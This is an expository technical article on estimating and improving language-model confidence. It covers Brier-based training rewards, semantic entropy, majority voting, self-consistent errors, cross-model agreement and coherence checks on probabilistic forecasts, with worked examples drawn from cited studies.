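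For reasoning models, a common reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right expects a reward of p whatever confidence it states. Damani and colleagues (2025) address this by basing part of the reward on the Brier score. With y for the outcome and c for the stated confidence, as before, such a reward is

reward = y − (c − y)²

The expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

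p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being correct, p. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states 1. The maximum expected reward is p², so getting more answers right still increases the reward.

The correctness term y is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Under the combined reward, this strategy earns zero, less than the p² from an honest attempt.

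A reward of this kind applies to the confidence stated after the answer. CALIBER, another training method, has separate targets for confidence before and after thinking. Before a model works on the coat question, a sensible confidence is the share of its attempts at that question that would succeed. Afterwards, it is the probability that this particular attempt succeeded. If a model solves the problem in 12 of 16 attempts, its confidence beforehand should be about 0.75. Its confidence afterwards should be high for the 12 correct attempts and low for the 4 incorrect ones, but should still average 0.75, which is the martingale property applied to repeated attempts at one question.

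According to the work on CalibSFT, models start with a narrow range of stated confidences, which is a practical obstacle to improving calibration with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. If the model says 0.9 or 0.95 after nearly every answer, it will almost never try 0.3, so it can't learn from the reward that 0.3 would have been better. One way around this is to give the model examples with a wider range of confidences before reinforcement learning begins.

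He et al. also suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective, which would be attractive for questions without an answer key. It would need to be combined with another objective, because a model that never changed its beliefs would get a perfect score of zero.

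## Sampling repeatedly and measuring agreement

Users can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers, even though few of them can retrain it. Agreement among the answers suggests which one to use and how far to trust it.

### From samples to a score

A tester sends the same question k times at a temperature above zero, starting afresh each time so that no sample can influence another. A program extracts the final answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Agreement is the share of samples in the largest group. If ten samples on the coat question give £120 seven times, £109.20 twice, and £114 once (from adding £30 instead of 30%), agreement is 0.7.

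Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account. If p_c is the share of samples in group c, then

SE = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

For groups of 7, 2 and 1, semantic entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It is 0 when all samples give the same answer and 2.30 when ten samples give ten different answers. Semantic entropy can differ between cases with the same agreement. If the three samples outside the largest group had all differed from each other, agreement would still be 0.7, but semantic entropy would be 0.94.

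Sentences are harder to group than prices. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and uses GPT-3.5 to judge this. The score therefore depends on how finely the judge distinguishes between answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the answers fell into separate groups and the model appeared uncertain.

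Long passages need an extra step, because two accurate biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered those questions several times. A claim had low semantic entropy if the new answers agreed with it and with each other.

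### Why agreement might indicate a right answer

Both scores assume that variation between samples reflects uncertainty about the answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave a reason to expect this on reasoning problems. These problems often have one right answer that can be reached in several valid ways, while mistakes can lead to many different answers. Correct chains of reasoning should therefore agree on their final answers more often than faulty ones.

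Wang and colleagues used this idea to raise accuracy, through a procedure now usually called majority voting. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and returned the most common answer, ignoring the reasoning itself. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single chain built from the top-scoring token at each step. The accuracy of UL2-20B, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

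In majority voting, the most common answer wins, even with less than half the votes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its samples. If the other 60% are scattered over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer will win almost every time, given enough samples. If 45% of the samples give the same wrong answer, that answer will win instead, and drawing more samples makes this more certain.

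Farquhar and colleagues used repeated samples to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that they change with the random draw. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Across six models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. They said the method's main limit is that it doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

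Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, express this limit as a formula. Let p be the probability that the model gives a certain answer, n the number of samples, and y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the tester uses the share of samples with that answer as its confidence, the expected squared error is

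p(1 − p) / n + (p − y)²

Only the first term depends on the number of samples. If a model wrongly answers £109.20 four times out of five, ten samples give an expected error of 0.016 + 0.64. A hundred samples reduce the first term to 0.0016 but leave the second at 0.64.

### Errors that every sample repeats

The extreme case is the self-consistent error, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined and measured in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0, then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They classed a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

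The count of self-consistent errors depends on the number of samples and the temperature. A model that gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95 will give it in all of 15 samples about 46% of the time, but in all of 50 samples only about 8%. A higher temperature would also make some self-consistent errors inconsistent.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

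They then tested how well several confidence signals separated right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ's science questions.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.925 | 0.792 |
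| Probes on two models' hidden states | 0.941 | 0.866 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. If all the samples agree, semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so a right answer can at best tie with a self-consistent error. The AUROC should then be 0.5 or slightly less, and it ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those signals to fail. They all did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors also look more like right answers inside the model.

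In practice, a tester sees a mix of both kinds of error. AUROC averages over pairs of right and wrong answers, so the AUROC for the mix is a weighted average of the two columns. Semantic entropy would have an AUROC of 0.80 if a fifth of Llama's errors were self-consistent, and 0.63 if three fifths were. It could therefore become less useful as models improve, because the errors it detects are the ones that disappear.

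### High agreement on hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often high agreement accompanies a wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four-option science questions, and AIME, which has competition problems with whole-number answers. Each data entry consists of 50 samples that one participant drew on one question under one condition.

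Ding compared agreement in each entry with whether the most common answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation was always positive but ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. The results on GPQA include the following:

| Model | Accuracy of the most common answer | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Share of those entries that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
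| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on most questions, and that answer was right 52% of the time. The figures imply that it was right on about 35% of the other questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, prompted for a direct answer on the same questions, the corresponding figures are 64% and about 32%. Agreement was therefore a better indicator of correctness for the smaller model, even though the two models were about equally accurate.

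Agreement was also a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. Its Brier scores on GPQA were between 0.26 and 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored. This is partly because agreement among four options can't fall much below 0.25, however unsure the model is. Recalibration could correct that, but not agreement's weak ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

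On 50 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for its verbal confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The sample was too small to establish any of these differences.

Some of the agreement between samples on GPQA may reflect where an option appears in the list. Ding took 48 questions, shuffled the options twice, and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did on 35%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

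Shuffling also lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Avoiding D can't explain this on its own, because the right answers were evenly spread over the four letters before shuffling. The confidence intervals for mini's two figures overlap, so part of the drop may be chance. Testers can guard against position effects by shuffling the options before each sample and counting agreement on the answer's content instead of its letter.

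Ding's figures have several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the model versions. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did, 0.89 against 0.82 on average, while both models got 48% right. GPT-4.1's calibration was again worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, which would make confident errors look more common than they are.

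GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, is no longer a leading model, and was not trained to write long chains, so the 48% is not an estimate for current models. Ding ran a smaller check on three newer Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, had agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% of the high-agreement answers from the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pattern resembles the one in the GPT-4.1 family, but Ding could not control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning.

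### Agreement between different models

If each model has its own persistent mistakes, a second model might reveal them. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

They therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model to read, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model:

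score = (1 − λ) × s_first + λ × s_second

The weight λ was chosen on a separate set of answers. On SciQ, adding a probe on Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866.

A second model can help because it makes different mistakes or because it is simply better. Tan and colleagues' tests on answers from Qwen2.5-7B roughly separate these effects. A probe on Qwen's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874 alone, and combining it with the Qwen probe added only 0.005. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from using a more capable model, which the user could also have asked for its own answer. A probe on the small Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.813 alone, slightly worse than the Qwen probe, but combining them gave 0.845, a gain that must come from information the Qwen probe missed.

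Comparing models' answers requires only text, while probes need access to hidden states. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how similar in meaning one model's samples were to each other and to other models' answers. They used the gap between the two as an extra uncertainty score and added it to the uncertainty from the model's own samples. Across ten tasks with long answers, the sum ranked answers better than the uncertainty from the model's own samples alone. Disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers in just those cases where one model's samples agreed.

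Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). GPT-4.1 matched Sonnet on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong (71%), and Opus on 6 of 12 (50%). To estimate how often wrong answers would match by chance, Ding randomly reassigned each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any preference for certain letters. The expected rates were much lower, at 31% for Haiku, 38% for Sonnet and 27% for Opus, though the Opus result could still be due to chance.

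These rates measure something different from the 9.6% overlap in Tan and colleagues' study, so the results don't contradict each other. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted all the questions on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those that the second model got right, and the answers were free text. Agreement between models is probably stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers.

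All four models were marked wrong on the same six of the 46 questions, but some of these answers may not be errors. On one question, the answer key lists B and every model answered D. Either the models share a misconception, perhaps from similar training data, or the key is wrong.

### How reasoning concentrates errors

Majority voting depends on how a model's wrong answers are distributed as well as how many there are. Althoubi tested whether reasoning changes that distribution. The main comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, because each has a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off without changing the model's weights. The study also included two Olmo and two Gemma models, for a total of 74,944 samples, with eight for each of 1,171 questions under each of eight model settings.

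Althoubi's collision index is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from a model's samples on one question, are the same. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose three of eight samples are right and five are wrong. If four of the wrong samples give one answer and the fifth gives another, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, and the wrong answer wins the vote by four to three. If all five wrong samples give different answers, the index is 0 and the right answer wins with three votes. The model is right equally often in both cases, but voting corrects its mistakes only in the second.

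Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong samples. AMC in the table below is another maths competition.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
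| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

With reasoning on, the index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. The models also gave far fewer distinct answers to the open-ended maths problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. On the multiple-choice sets, the models used the same four or ten options in both modes, but their wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. A preference for certain positions can't explain the increase, because the weights and the prompt stayed the same.

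Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two averages cover different questions. To correct for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. Too few AMC questions remained for the 32B model, but the index rose in all nine other comparisons. The evidence from any single comparison is weaker, because some cover as few as 12 questions and six of the nine confidence intervals include zero. The ten original comparisons also come from two models in one family, so they aren't ten independent tests.

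Errors in the answer key could explain some of the increase. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons well will keep reaching the true answer, and the grader will record the same "mistake" every time. With reasoning off, the model will reach the true answer less often and give more varied answers. Limiting the comparison to questions that both modes get wrong doesn't remove this effect and might make it larger.

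On MATH-500, voting among eight samples removed about the same share of Qwen3-8B's single-sample errors with reasoning on (31%) as with it off (32%). Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points with reasoning on, compared with 5.0 points with it off, because the model had fewer errors left to correct. Its single-sample accuracy was already 94.8% with reasoning on and 84.4% with it off. For the 32B model, voting removed 29% of errors with reasoning on and 30% with it off.

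Reasoning makes voting less likely to reach the right answer on questions where fewer than half the samples are right, but it also makes such questions rarer, and the two effects nearly cancel. Voting errors come mainly from these questions, because when most samples are right, the vote is almost always right, however the wrong answers are distributed. On average, they made up 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, a reduction by a factor of 2.7.

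The first half of that explanation has weaker support. Among questions where some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Reasoning models have so few questions in this category that a much larger test would be needed to tell.

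Reasoning may also make agreement slightly worse at ranking answers. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.869 with reasoning off to 0.805 with it on for the 8B model, and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the 32B model. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed, and none was conclusive. Welch and colleagues found that agreement became better calibrated when vision-language models reasoned, but calibration can improve while ranking gets worse.

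Even so, agreement was the best single signal in Althoubi's study, with an AUROC between 0.845 and 0.898 for each model when all five benchmarks were pooled. On GPQA alone, it ranged from 0.605 to 0.800. Ding's correlations were therefore probably weak partly because the questions were very hard. Some were also multiple choice, where lucky guesses limit how well any signal can predict correctness.

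### Weighting the votes

A majority vote gives every sampled chain equal weight, regardless of the model's confidence in it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues instead weighted each of PaLM's chains by its token probability, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. The chains had such similar probabilities that the weights made little difference.

Althoubi tested the idea more widely, using six confidence signals and a formula that combined them. Testing these seven methods across eight model settings and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with plain voting. After correction for the number of tests, none of them showed a statistically significant improvement. Without the correction, only five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

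The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting may therefore help slightly, but with eight samples it changes too few answers to matter much. In a vote of six to two, for example, the two dissenting samples would win only if their average weight were more than three times that of the other six.

Zhou and colleagues report better results from a method that also discards some samples. They add up the probabilities of the distinct reasoning chains that lead to each answer, and drop chains whose probability is very low. On four sets of maths problems, the method matched the accuracy of plain voting while using half as many samples or fewer. With equal numbers of samples, it did 1.29% better on average than existing methods.

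The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Althoubi tested weighting but not methods that drop samples. Zhou and colleagues' gain in accuracy is also small. Their analysis suggests this is because adding up probabilities reduces the error from drawing too few samples but doesn't change the (p − y)² term. If a model puts most of its probability on a wrong answer, estimating that probability more efficiently will produce the same wrong answer from fewer samples.

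### What the extra samples cost

Repeated sampling uses many tokens with reasoning models. In Althoubi's study, the two Qwen models wrote an average of 6,324 tokens per answer with reasoning on and 1,405 with it off, so eight samples with reasoning would take about 50,000 tokens per question. A user who has to choose between reasoning and voting would usually do better with reasoning. On MATH-500, a single sample from Qwen3-8B with reasoning was right 94.8% of the time and used about half as many tokens as a vote among eight samples without reasoning, which was right 89.4% of the time.

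Checking agreement during sampling can reduce the number of samples a vote needs. If the first several samples give the same answer, further ones are unlikely to change the result, so sampling can stop. Ding simulated such a stopping rule on the samples already collected and found that it needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate. The rule works even when agreement is a poor guide to correctness, because it only has to predict which answer will win the vote.

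Ding also simulated a system that started with a cheap model and passed a question to a more expensive one when agreement was low. On GPQA, its accuracy was at most 36%, while GPT-4.1 mini alone scored 40% and GPT-4.1 alone scored 33%. Low agreement identified harder questions better than random selection would have, but the system sent them to a larger model that was no better at answering them.

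## Testing whether answers to related questions fit together

Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, but a different question might. Suppose a model always answers that the coat cost £109.20 before the discount. A tester could open a new session and ask what a £109.20 coat costs with 30% off. If the model gets this right, it will answer £76.44, not the £84 in the original question. The tester then knows, without an answer key, that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

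The same approach works for confidence estimates, and it is most useful when nobody has the answers yet, as with forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a system that tests a model's forecasts against each other as soon as the model makes them. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that won't resolve until 2028.

### Building linked questions

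Paleka and colleagues started with questions whose outcomes were known, so they could compare coherence with accuracy. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, such as the negation of a question or a combination of two. Random pairs would produce odd combinations, such as a question about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model rated candidate pairs for relevance and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected any set in which the intended relation didn't hold, because a badly written negation makes a coherent model look incoherent. Finally, each model forecast every question in a separate session.

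Paleka and colleagues used ten checks. The table shows five of them, with examples about rain in Leeds and York on Saturday.

| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The confidences in P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.6 for rain in Leeds, 0.5 for no rain in Leeds |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same confidence | 0.6 for "rain in Leeds", 0.7 for "rainfall in Leeds" |
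| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q gets at least as much confidence as P | 0.6 for rain in Leeds on Saturday, 0.5 for rain there at the weekend |
| Conjunction | "P and Q" gets no more than either part, and at least the sum of the parts minus 1 | 0.8 for Leeds, 0.7 for York, 0.4 for both |
| Conditional probability | The confidence in P, times the confidence in Q given P, equals the confidence in "P and Q" | 0.8 for Leeds, 0.75 for York if it rains in Leeds, 0.5 for both |

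The lower limit for a conjunction comes from the chances of staying dry. If Leeds has a 0.2 chance of no rain and York a 0.3 chance, the probability that at least one stays dry is at most 0.5, so the probability that both get rain is at least 0.5. The conjunction check therefore accepts any probability from 0.5 to 0.7. The conditional check is stricter because it allows only one value, 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

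### Pricing an inconsistency

The simplest score for the negation check is how far the sum of the two confidences is from 1. But this score treats 0.5 and 0.6 the same as 0.99 and 0.11, because both pairs sum to 1.1. The second pair is a bigger conflict, since one answer implies a 1% chance that P is false and the other implies an 11% chance.

Paleka and colleagues instead calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This is a Dutch book with a different betting rule. The model's confidences are the opening prices, which the trader can move. A trader who moves a price from a to p gains ln(p/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't. One of these is negative, so any single bet can lose money.

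Let a be the model's confidence in P and b its confidence in not-P, and suppose the trader moves these prices to p and q. If P is true, the trader's total gain is

ln(p/a) + ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)) = ln[ p(1 − q) / (a(1 − b)) ]

If P is false, it is

ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln(q/b) = ln[ (1 − p)q / ((1 − a)b) ]

The trader wants the smaller of these gains to be as large as possible. For any fixed value of p(1 − q), the product (1 − p)q is largest when p equals 1 − q, so the best new prices add up to 1. The gains then become ln[p² / (a(1 − b))] and ln[(1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)]. Raising p increases one and reduces the other, so the guaranteed profit peaks where they are equal:

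p = √(a(1 − b)) / ( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

Substituting this p into either gain gives the arbitrage measure for negation:

V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

With confidences of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots in the formula for V are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. With confidences of 0.99 and 0.11, the square roots are 0.939 and 0.033, which add up to 0.972, so V is about 0.057. Both pairs of confidences add up to 1.1, but the guaranteed profit is more than five times as large for the second pair. If the confidences add up to exactly 1, the square roots do too, and V is zero.

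A model's forecasts usually vary a little from run to run, but small inconsistencies have little effect on V. Confidences of 0.5 and 0.6 give a V of about 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.51 give only 0.0001, so a tenth of the excess produces a hundredth of the profit. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01. They apply the same definition to all ten checks, and because V is always a profit, they can add up the results.

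### Whether coherent forecasters are better forecasters

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Most answered 5,000 sets of linked questions.

On the questions from forecasting sites, even o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 41% of the conditional checks, but only 27% of the consequence checks and 24% of the conjunction checks. The lower rates may reflect checks that are easier to pass by chance rather than a better handling of those relations. Two unrelated numbers will satisfy "at least as large as" about half the time, but will rarely add up to 1.

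Paleka and colleagues then compared each forecaster's average violation with its average Brier score. A positive correlation in the table below means that forecasters with larger violations tended to make worse forecasts.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
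| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The paper's introduction mentions correlations above 0.9 for some checks, but in the full results only the conditional check exceeds 0.9, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions. That figure is probably too high, because it is the best result from ten checks on a small group of forecasters. The same check's correlation of 0.71 on news questions suggests that some of the relationship is real. For the negation check, the correlation changed sign between the two sets, so a low violation on that check is weak evidence about a forecaster.

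Better models may simply be better at everything, including coherence. To examine this possibility, Paleka and colleagues correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Brier scores correlated much more strongly with results on the conditional check, but only slightly more strongly with results on the ten checks combined.

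Part of the reason may be that the conditional check is hard to pass without a sensible forecast. A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The only constant answers that pass the conditional check are 0 and 1, and both fail the negation check.

Each data point is one forecaster's average over thousands of questions, so these correlations can't establish that any single answer is right. They suggest that someone choosing between two 2024 models without knowing any outcomes should have favored the one with smaller conditional violations. They don't show that one model's coherent forecasts are more accurate than its incoherent ones. *Latent Coherence* offers some evidence that persistent incoherence on a single item is a sign of error, but the absence of such incoherence is much weaker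 evidence that an answer is right.

### Separate sessions and shared conversations

Newer models still fail these checks when they answer in separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on questions about future events. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules similar to the negation, paraphrase and consequence checks. With separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When a model answered all the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma had a single violation in 30 scenarios.

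Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one chat to the next. The results fit this conclusion, although some of the violations across chats may be small differences between random samples. In a shared conversation, a model that has given an event a probability of 0.6 can subtract that from 1 and answer 0.4 for the event not happening. The 0.4 is coherent with the first answer but wasn't estimated separately, so it provides no evidence about whether the 0.6 was a good estimate. Testers should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, while someone who needs coherent numbers for a decision should ask for them all at once.

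Filbry and colleagues didn't compare coherence with forecasting accuracy, so their results leave open whether Paleka and colleagues' correlations would hold for these models.

Contradictions also occur in questions that don't involve probability. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two items came first in time, for every pair in a set of 20. For each answer, they drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, the arrows form a loop, and no timeline can fit all three answers. Lin and colleagues arranged the items in the order the answers mostly supported, then counted the arrows that pointed backwards.

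A set of 20 items has 190 pairs, so OpenAI's o4-mini, with 28 backward arrows on each of two sets, scored 14.74% on both. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.68% and 9.50% on the same sets. These scores are upper limits, since a better ordering might leave fewer arrows pointing backwards. In another test, the models had to work out a family tree from ten given relations. DeepSeek-R1 made one person both the great-grandfather of one relative and the grandmother of another.

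### Why confidence near 1 passes some checks

The choice of confidence signal strongly affects how coherent a model appears. Matta and colleagues group their tests into three families. Structural tests check whether confidence follows the rules of probability. Faithfulness tests check whether confidence stays the same when someone rewords the question or the answer. Usefulness tests cover calibration and discrimination.

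These tests were applied to three signals from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking: verbal confidence, P(True), and agreement among 16 samples. The product-rule test applies the conditional probability check to two-step questions.

| Test | Verbal | P(True) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
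| Average gap in the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

Agreement always passes the test of totals because the shares of 16 samples must add up to 1. Verbal confidence did by far the best on the product rule and the worst on every other test. The model stated a confidence near 1 for almost everything, which satisfies the product rule because 1 = 1 × 1, even if every answer is wrong.

A model that reports confidence close to 1 on every question will pass the paraphrase and consequence checks, because rewording a question can't change the confidence much and a harder question can't get noticeably more confidence than an easier one. A set of checks therefore needs at least one that a model can pass only if some of its confidences are low, such as negation or the test of totals.

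### How much of the 31% is incoherence

Matta and colleagues' most quoted result comes from a version of the consequence check. They compared the model's confidence on two-step questions, such as "Which river runs through the city where this composer was born?", with its confidence on the second step alone, after telling it the correct answer to the first (here, the city). They reason that the whole question can't be easier than its second step, so the model shouldn't be more confident about it. When confidence was measured by agreement, the model was more confident about the whole question in 31% of cases. With saturated confidences, the rate was only 4.9%.

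Random variation could produce many of these violations. If a model's long-run agreement on a question is 0.8, the standard error with 16 samples is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 16) = 0.1. If the long-run agreement is 0.8 for both the whole question and its second step, the model obeys the rule, but the measured agreement will still be higher for the whole question about 41% of the time. If the long-run agreement is 0.7 for the whole question and 0.8 for the second step, this will happen about 19% of the time.

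The 31% may not all be noise, however. When a model gives the same answer in every sample for both questions, the measured values tie and no violation occurs, so the share due to noise depends on how often this happened. Larger violations are less likely to be noise. With true values of 0.8, chance alone puts the whole question ahead by more than 0.3 only about 2% of the time. Matta and colleagues describe the drops in confidence as substantial, so a count of the drops above 0.3 would be more convincing than a count of all of them.

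They argue that sampling noise didn't cause the violations. When they went from 4 samples to 16 across six models, the average gap between reworded versions of a question grew from 0.438 to 0.508. If noise were the cause, the gap would have shrunk. This is reasonable evidence about rewording, but it doesn't cover the comparison between a question and its second step.

The rule itself is also flawed, because a model whose answers fit together can violate it. Suppose the model assigns high probability to the composer having been born in Paris and therefore answers "the Seine" in 15 of 16 samples. In fact the composer was born in Limoges. When the tester supplies this fact and asks for the river, the model answers "the Vienne" in only 10 of 16 samples. The check counts this as a violation, but the drop occurs because the model was wrong about the birthplace and is less confident about Limoges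 than about Paris. The product-rule test has the same flaw, since it multiplies by the model's confidence in the correct first step even when the model reached its answer through a different one.

Some unknown share of the 31% is therefore noise, and some is ordinary factual error. The results for smaller models don't help estimate these shares. Those models' violation rates ranged from 14% to 40%, but the reported standard errors imply that each rate was based on only about 14 to 40 questions.

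### Making a model more coherent

If coherent forecasters tend to be better, forcing a forecaster to be coherent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their program takes a question, generates a related one, gets a forecast for each, and returns the price that the trader in the arbitrage calculation would set. For forecasts of 0.5 on P and 0.6 on not-P, the formula for p gives 0.449. They also ran the program on its own output, up to four levels deep.

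The forecasts became more coherent with each level on the checks the program used, with the largest gain on negation. But the program didn't reliably make them more coherent on other checks, or more accurate. The arithmetic suggests why, since 0.449 is a compromise between the model's direct forecast of 0.5 and the 0.4 implied by its answer about not-P. If the true probability is 0.1, any compromise between those two estimates is far too high. This was a limited experiment on one small model, so other methods might do better.

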